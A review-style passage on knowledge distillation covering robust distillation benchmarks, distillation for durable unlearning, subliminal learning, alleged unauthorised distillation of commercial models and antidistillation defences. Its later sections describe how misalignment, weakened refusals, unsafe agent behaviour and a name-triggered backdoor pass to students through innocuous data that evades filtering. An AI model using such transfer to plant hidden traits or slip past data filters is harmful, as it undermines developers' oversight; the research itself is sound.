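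*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) repeated the test with some of the most robust networks available. The students were again ResNet-18s trained with RSLAD on CIFAR-10, and all accuracies are under AutoAttack. The last column is the drop in the student's robust accuracy from its peak to the end of training, measured with a 20-step attack.

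| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Overfitting, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Two of the students did worse than the 46.46% reached by a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher. The teachers' size cannot fully explain these results, because the Rebuffi network's student did almost 10 points better than the Gowal network's, even though the Rebuffi network is much larger.

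Both poor teachers gave the correct class a probability near 1 even on images altered to fool the student, so their soft targets were close to hard labels and no longer limited overfitting. To test this, Lee and Chung mixed the correct label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs in increasing amounts. As the targets became more confident, the students' outputs under attack varied more from one training set to another, and greater variation was associated with more overfitting.

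They also measured how often an attack on the student transfers to the teacher. They counted an image as transferable if the student's attack moved the teacher's output at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image. For the Chen teacher, 98% of images were transferable, compared with 15% for the Gowal teacher. In one experiment, training on only the 4,839 transferable images gave a robust accuracy of 44.00%, close to the 44.42% from training on all 50,000.

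Their 2026 paper proposes a mechanism based on the images that small networks cannot learn robustly. In a two-class problem, if the student cannot represent an image's only robust feature, it can do no better than a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the image does not change the student. If the teacher recognises the feature and gives a probability near 1, the gradient stays near −0.5. The student can then reduce its loss only by memorising the random details of that image, and these details eventually outweigh the robust features it has learned.

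Lee and Chung proved this for a two-layer network that they designed to be unable to detect the feature, so the proof does not show how often it happens in real networks. Their experiments on photographs do support it, because students tended to be more robust when their teachers were more uncertain about the unlearnable images. A developer can measure that uncertainty before distilling, which makes it a more useful guide than the teacher's own robustness. The explanation also makes capacity relevant again, because which images are unlearnable depends on the student's architecture.

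### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Chung (2025) tried to make the overconfident teachers usable. Their method, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered version. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. An output split 0.6 to 0.4 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, while an output of 0.99 for one class, with the rest spread evenly over nine others, has an entropy of 0.08. The second image therefore counts at most about a ninth as much as the first.

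The table gives their results in per cent, again with AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and student | Teacher, attacked | TRADES, no teacher, attacked | SAAD, clean | SAAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.71 | 46.46 | 84.27 | 50.34 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 73.71 | 46.50 | 82.04 | 49.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 42.66 | 22.32 | 59.11 | 27.58 |
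| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 31.30 | 13.33 | 57.16 | 23.42 |

With the same CIFAR-10 teacher, the method that SAAD modifies gave the ResNet-18 44.94%, so SAAD's weighting added more than 5 points. The SAAD student was still more than 23 points behind its teacher. A teacher from the Chen family produced better students, with 52.69% for SAAD and 52.55% and 52.43% for two older methods. The choice of teacher therefore mattered more than the choice among the newest methods. Progress has been slow, since RSLAD had reached 51.49% with the same architecture in 2021, though in a different training set-up.

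Other groups are still proposing variants. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their students beat adversarially trained networks of the same architecture on both clean and attacked images. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) pair each attack on the student with a second altered image, on which the teacher does at least as well as on the clean original. They report consistent gains over strong earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in both white-box and transfer tests. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the approach to certified robustness, where a mathematical proof guarantees that no change within the limit alters the prediction.

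Students' robustness is partly specific to the attacks used in training. Lee and Chung took a SAAD student whose robust accuracy was 50.35% and tested it against six kinds of attack that it had not trained on. Some made larger changes to the images, and others altered them in different ways. The student's accuracy fell to 27.19%, while students of the same teacher trained with six older methods scored between 18.25% and 24.83%.

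## What a student inherits: capabilities, safeguards and hidden traits

Some robust teachers passed on little of their robustness through their outputs on clean photographs, which suggests that a student learns only what its teacher's outputs show. If that were always true, a developer could remove a dangerous ability by suppressing it in a teacher and distilling a new model, and a list of random numbers could not pass on a teacher's liking for a politician. A company that copied a rival's model by training on its answers to programming questions would also get the programming skill without the refusals.

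Experiments support the idea about suppressed abilities and contradict the one about number lists. There is very little data on copied commercial models, despite many accusations of copying.

### Removing a capability by distilling

Unlearning methods train a language model to stop showing a particular ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The effect is usually shallow, and a few steps of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) can bring the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation could make the removal last.

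Researchers trained small language models on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove their ability in Korean. In a second set of experiments, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" for each case, a model trained without the unwanted material.

Their first experiment separated a model's behavior from what its weights contain. They trained a bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on English and Korean text until the two models' outputs hardly differed, and did the same with a network that started from random weights. They then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and compared the fastest learning of each. The student that started out bilingual regained Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student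 that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. Both students had given nearly the same outputs before this training, so the difference must have been in their weights.

A likely explanation is that suppressing an ability takes only a small change to the weights. Most of what the model learned about Korean stays in place, and a little retraining reverses the change. A student that starts from random weights has no suppressed knowledge of Korean to recover, because it could match the outputs it was trained on without learning the language.

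A developer with an existing model has no oracle, so the practical version uses a teacher that has gone through ordinary unlearning:

1. Suppress the ability in the teacher. One method, MaxEnt, trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material and to predict as before on everything else.
2. Create a network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train this student to match the teacher's probabilities on unlabelled pretraining data.

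The students relearned the unwanted skills far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher that had unlearned poorly. It still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, so its outputs showed some of the ability.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried overwriting only part of the teacher, a method they call UNDO:

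$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the weights, *N* is random weights and β is their scale. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1 it is a new network. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has made one pass through the pretraining data. A higher α makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

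The evidence is weaker for a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. Relearning slowed for both the biology and the cybersecurity questions. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The team suspects that it trained the student too little, using only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for a model of commercial size.

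An attacker can still teach the model a removed skill, just as even the oracle learns Korean when trained on it. Distillation takes away the attacker's head start, so the protection is limited by how hard the skill is to learn from scratch.

### Traits that travel through number lists

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model that it loved owls. Then they asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt. This copy, the student, also developed a preference for owls.

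Fine-tuning on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers in many ways, so as a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a second student on lists from the same model without the owl prompt. The effect is the difference between the two students. The work, later published in *Nature*, also covers other data, including computer code and written-out reasoning, and other traits, including misalignment (a tendency towards harmful behaviour).

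Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher and five training runs per trait. They confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 0.06% of answers from a Qwen student trained on ordinary lists, and in about 78% of answers from one trained on lists from a Trump-loving teacher.

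However, the effect varied by animal, task and model. Qwen students became less likely to name some of the animals their teachers favored, including the elephant, the dog and the tiger. Continuing chess openings instead of number lists also produced the effect, but a weaker one. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none, and Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why.

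Filtering the data for references to owls or politicians will not stop any of this, because the data contains none. When the team trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model that preferred pandas from the control lists, it did barely better than guessing.

Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points to one of the original controls, in which shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect, which suggests that their order matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with Pythia, a family of small research models. They replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, weighted only by how often the biased teacher had started a list with it. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived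 in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of research models. For some models, then, a large part of the signal is the teacher's slightly more frequent use of certain numbers.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, that lowers some loss, for example by making "owl" a more likely answer. On any other input, its outputs shift by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student now takes a gradient step of size η to reduce its squared distance from these shifted outputs, it moves by

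$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher took a gradient descent step on the owl loss, a small enough step by the student also lowers that loss, or at worst has no first-order effect on it. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

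A model with two weights shows how this happens. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls depends only on the first weight, while its output on number lists is the sum of the two. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each, which gives it half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's number output were instead the second weight minus the first, training would reach the same 0.1 by lowering the first weight to −0.05 and raising the second to 0.05, and the student would end up disliking owls. What a student learns from the numbers therefore depends on how changes to its weights affect its output, and two models that start from the same weights share this relationship.

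The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether its result holds over a full training run. They gave a small digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits through its ten ordinary outputs. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the three extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

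At each step, Kitkana and Arora also compared the direction that would improve digit recognition with the direction in which the student was moving. The two were almost perpendicular, but they agreed slightly on about 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from every update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

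Training a student to match three meaningless outputs on unlimited noise lets an unusually large amount of information pass from the teacher. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a more restricted setup. Their teacher could classify both digits and clothes, and they trained it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from a version of the teacher without this fault and learned to match the teacher only on digits. Two convolutional networks picked up almost none of the confusion, while a very small network of a simpler kind picked up about 40% of it. Zhang and Chen found that the amount depends on how much the hidden change affects the outputs the student sees.

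### How far the effect reaches

Two papers from June 2026 suggested that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in about 50% of answers under the prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

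Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. They measured the average shift that a prompt like the owl one caused in the teacher's activations. Cancelling this shift while the teacher wrote its number lists removed nearly all of the effect on the student, and adding it without any prompt produced the effect. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why a trait rarely passes from one model to another.

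Results from October 2026 contradict parts of both accounts. Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all of a model's weights, although their model had only 160 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the Qwen model in the earlier work. They also got it when the teacher and student were different models. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases.

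| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
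| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. The rows for the same model correspond to the theorem's shared start, since the teacher and student have identical weights until fine-tuning begins. The effect is far larger in those rows than in the others. It can occur without a shared start, but it is then usually small.

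This matters in ordinary practice because developers often give a student its teacher's weights, as with the pruned Minitron models. It also matters for unlearning. A student with random weights doesn't share a starting point with its teacher, so a suppressed skill couldn't return by that route. An UNDO student keeps some of its teacher's weights, and the more it keeps, the faster it relearns the skill. No experiment in these papers tested whether subliminal learning contributes to this relearning.

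Students can inherit more serious traits than a liking for owls in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained on unrelated data became better at counting letters, with accuracy rising from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering direction reached only 48.8%, so one direction can't be the whole mechanism. Another student acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. It answered in French after seeing a female name, although its training data were number lists containing no names or French.

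### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

The disputes of 2026 concern students whose developers had no permission to use the teacher. In February, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, programming and using software tools.

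Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which goes beyond copying outputs because it would let a model learn by reinforcement from Claude's scores instead of its text. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details of the requests and information from industry partners. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic says the exchanges broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, a narrower claim than the violation of corporate law that Fortune (2026) described.

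The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student gained. DeepSeek's own distilled models learned from about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could noticeably improve a particular skill, though they could not replace pretraining.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says that distillation is the core of their strategy and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

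Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later still. R1 dates from January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, which could account for some of the later entries, but GPT-5 came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher contributed what to which student, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

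"Billions of tokens" is also a modest amount for pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues used up to 512 billion in a study of fairly small models. Stolen answers could still be valuable in the later stages of training, where a developer needs fewer but better examples. A token count is not enough to support the claim that these answers are the core of six companies' work.

China has rejected the accusations. Critics have also objected that the accusers built their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. That weakens the argument that training on someone else's output is wrong in itself, but it doesn't settle who collected what. The legal issues also differ, since the critics' complaint concerns copyright and the accusers' complaint mainly concerns contracts.

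In October 2026 Anthropic claimed that distillers were now harvesting 90 to 99% less data. Only the company can verify the figure, and it can count only the harvesting it detects. The count would fall whether distillers had stopped or had learned to look like ordinary customers.

### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's main security argument is that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities therefore spread without them. Its post includes no measurements to support this. A proper test would give the same harmful requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation.

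The claim is probably partly true. Some safeguards, such as account bans and filters that screen requests, run on the provider's systems rather than in the model, so a student cannot learn them. The model's refusals are part of its outputs, but they appear only when someone makes a request it should refuse. A distiller who collects solutions to programming problems will see few of them.

There is little direct evidence that distillation weakens safeguards. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) write that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour such as resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They cite a press report that DeepSeek's chatbot failed every safety test researchers tried. This shows that the chatbot was poorly protected, but not that distillation was the cause, because a company that puts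 little effort into safety training can get the same result without distilling from a teacher.

Controlled experiments have mostly examined the reverse problem, a teacher whose own safeguards are damaged. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened teachers' refusals by set amounts, then distilled them using only harmless data. The students inherited part of the weakness. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and was 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama 2, where transfer occurred only once the teacher's refusals had weakened past a certain point. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, passed on unsafe behaviour even when a safety filter was applied to the training data.

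The theorem on subliminal learning applies to good and bad traits alike, so a cautious teacher could in principle pass on its caution in the same way. But the effect is strong only when both models start from the same weights, so a company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would see little of it. How such a model handles dangerous requests will depend mostly on any safety training its developer adds.

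The same reasoning limits the other half of Anthropic's claim. If a teacher refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, its outputs don't contain the explanation, and the unlearning experiments suggest a student won't learn it from them. A distiller can more easily obtain general skills like programming and planning, which the teacher demonstrates freely and which are as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. Any specialised knowledge of weapons would have to come mainly from the student's pretraining, or from requests that got past the teacher's refusals.

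### Answers that teach badly

Besides looking for suspicious accounts, providers can try to make their models' answers less useful as training data. Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling. A language model usually has several acceptable choices for the next token, and the method favours those that would most impair a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student will train on the text, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in:

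1. Choose a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and compute the gradient *g* of the proxy's loss on it.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly along *g*, which makes it a little worse at mathematics.
3. For each possible next token, subtract the log-probability given by the original proxy from the one given by the damaged copy, and divide by the size of the move, ε.
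4. Add this score, multiplied by a strength λ, to the teacher's own log-probability for the token, and sample from the result.

In symbols, with τ for the sampling temperature,

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

A token gets a high score if the damaged copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Training on that token moves a student's weights in the direction of the damage.

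The strength λ is hard to set because its effect on token probabilities is exponential. Suppose an absurd word has a probability of 0.01% at τ = 1, its score times λ is 5, and all other tokens score zero. The word's probability rises to about 1.5%. Doubling λ raises it to 69%.

The tests used two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher was one of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a smaller Qwen and the student was a Llama model. Savani and colleagues compared their method with raising the sampling temperature, which also degrades the text. The higher temperature had to cut the teacher's accuracy to 20% to make the student worse than it had been before distillation, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student for a 20%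 drop in the teacher's on a set of school-level problems.

Paying customers bear that 20% drop in accuracy, and they also get less readable reasoning. In the published samples, a teacher with 82% accuracy reasons clearly apart from the occasional stray phrase. At 71% accuracy, one answer begins by repeating the word "fiber" and declining to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. At 28% accuracy, much of the reasoning is gibberish in more than one language. Each token also requires two extra runs of the proxy.

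Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Antidistillation sampling does make the service worse for them when it is set strong enough to work well. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses only for suspected distillers, which would spare most users. However, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without being told.

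Distillers can also respond to these defences by training the student further. The original tests trained students only on the altered text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added reinforcement learning after distillation and concluded that such defences then fail easily. The defences are especially vulnerable in mathematics and programming, where a developer can check answers automatically without further help from the teacher.
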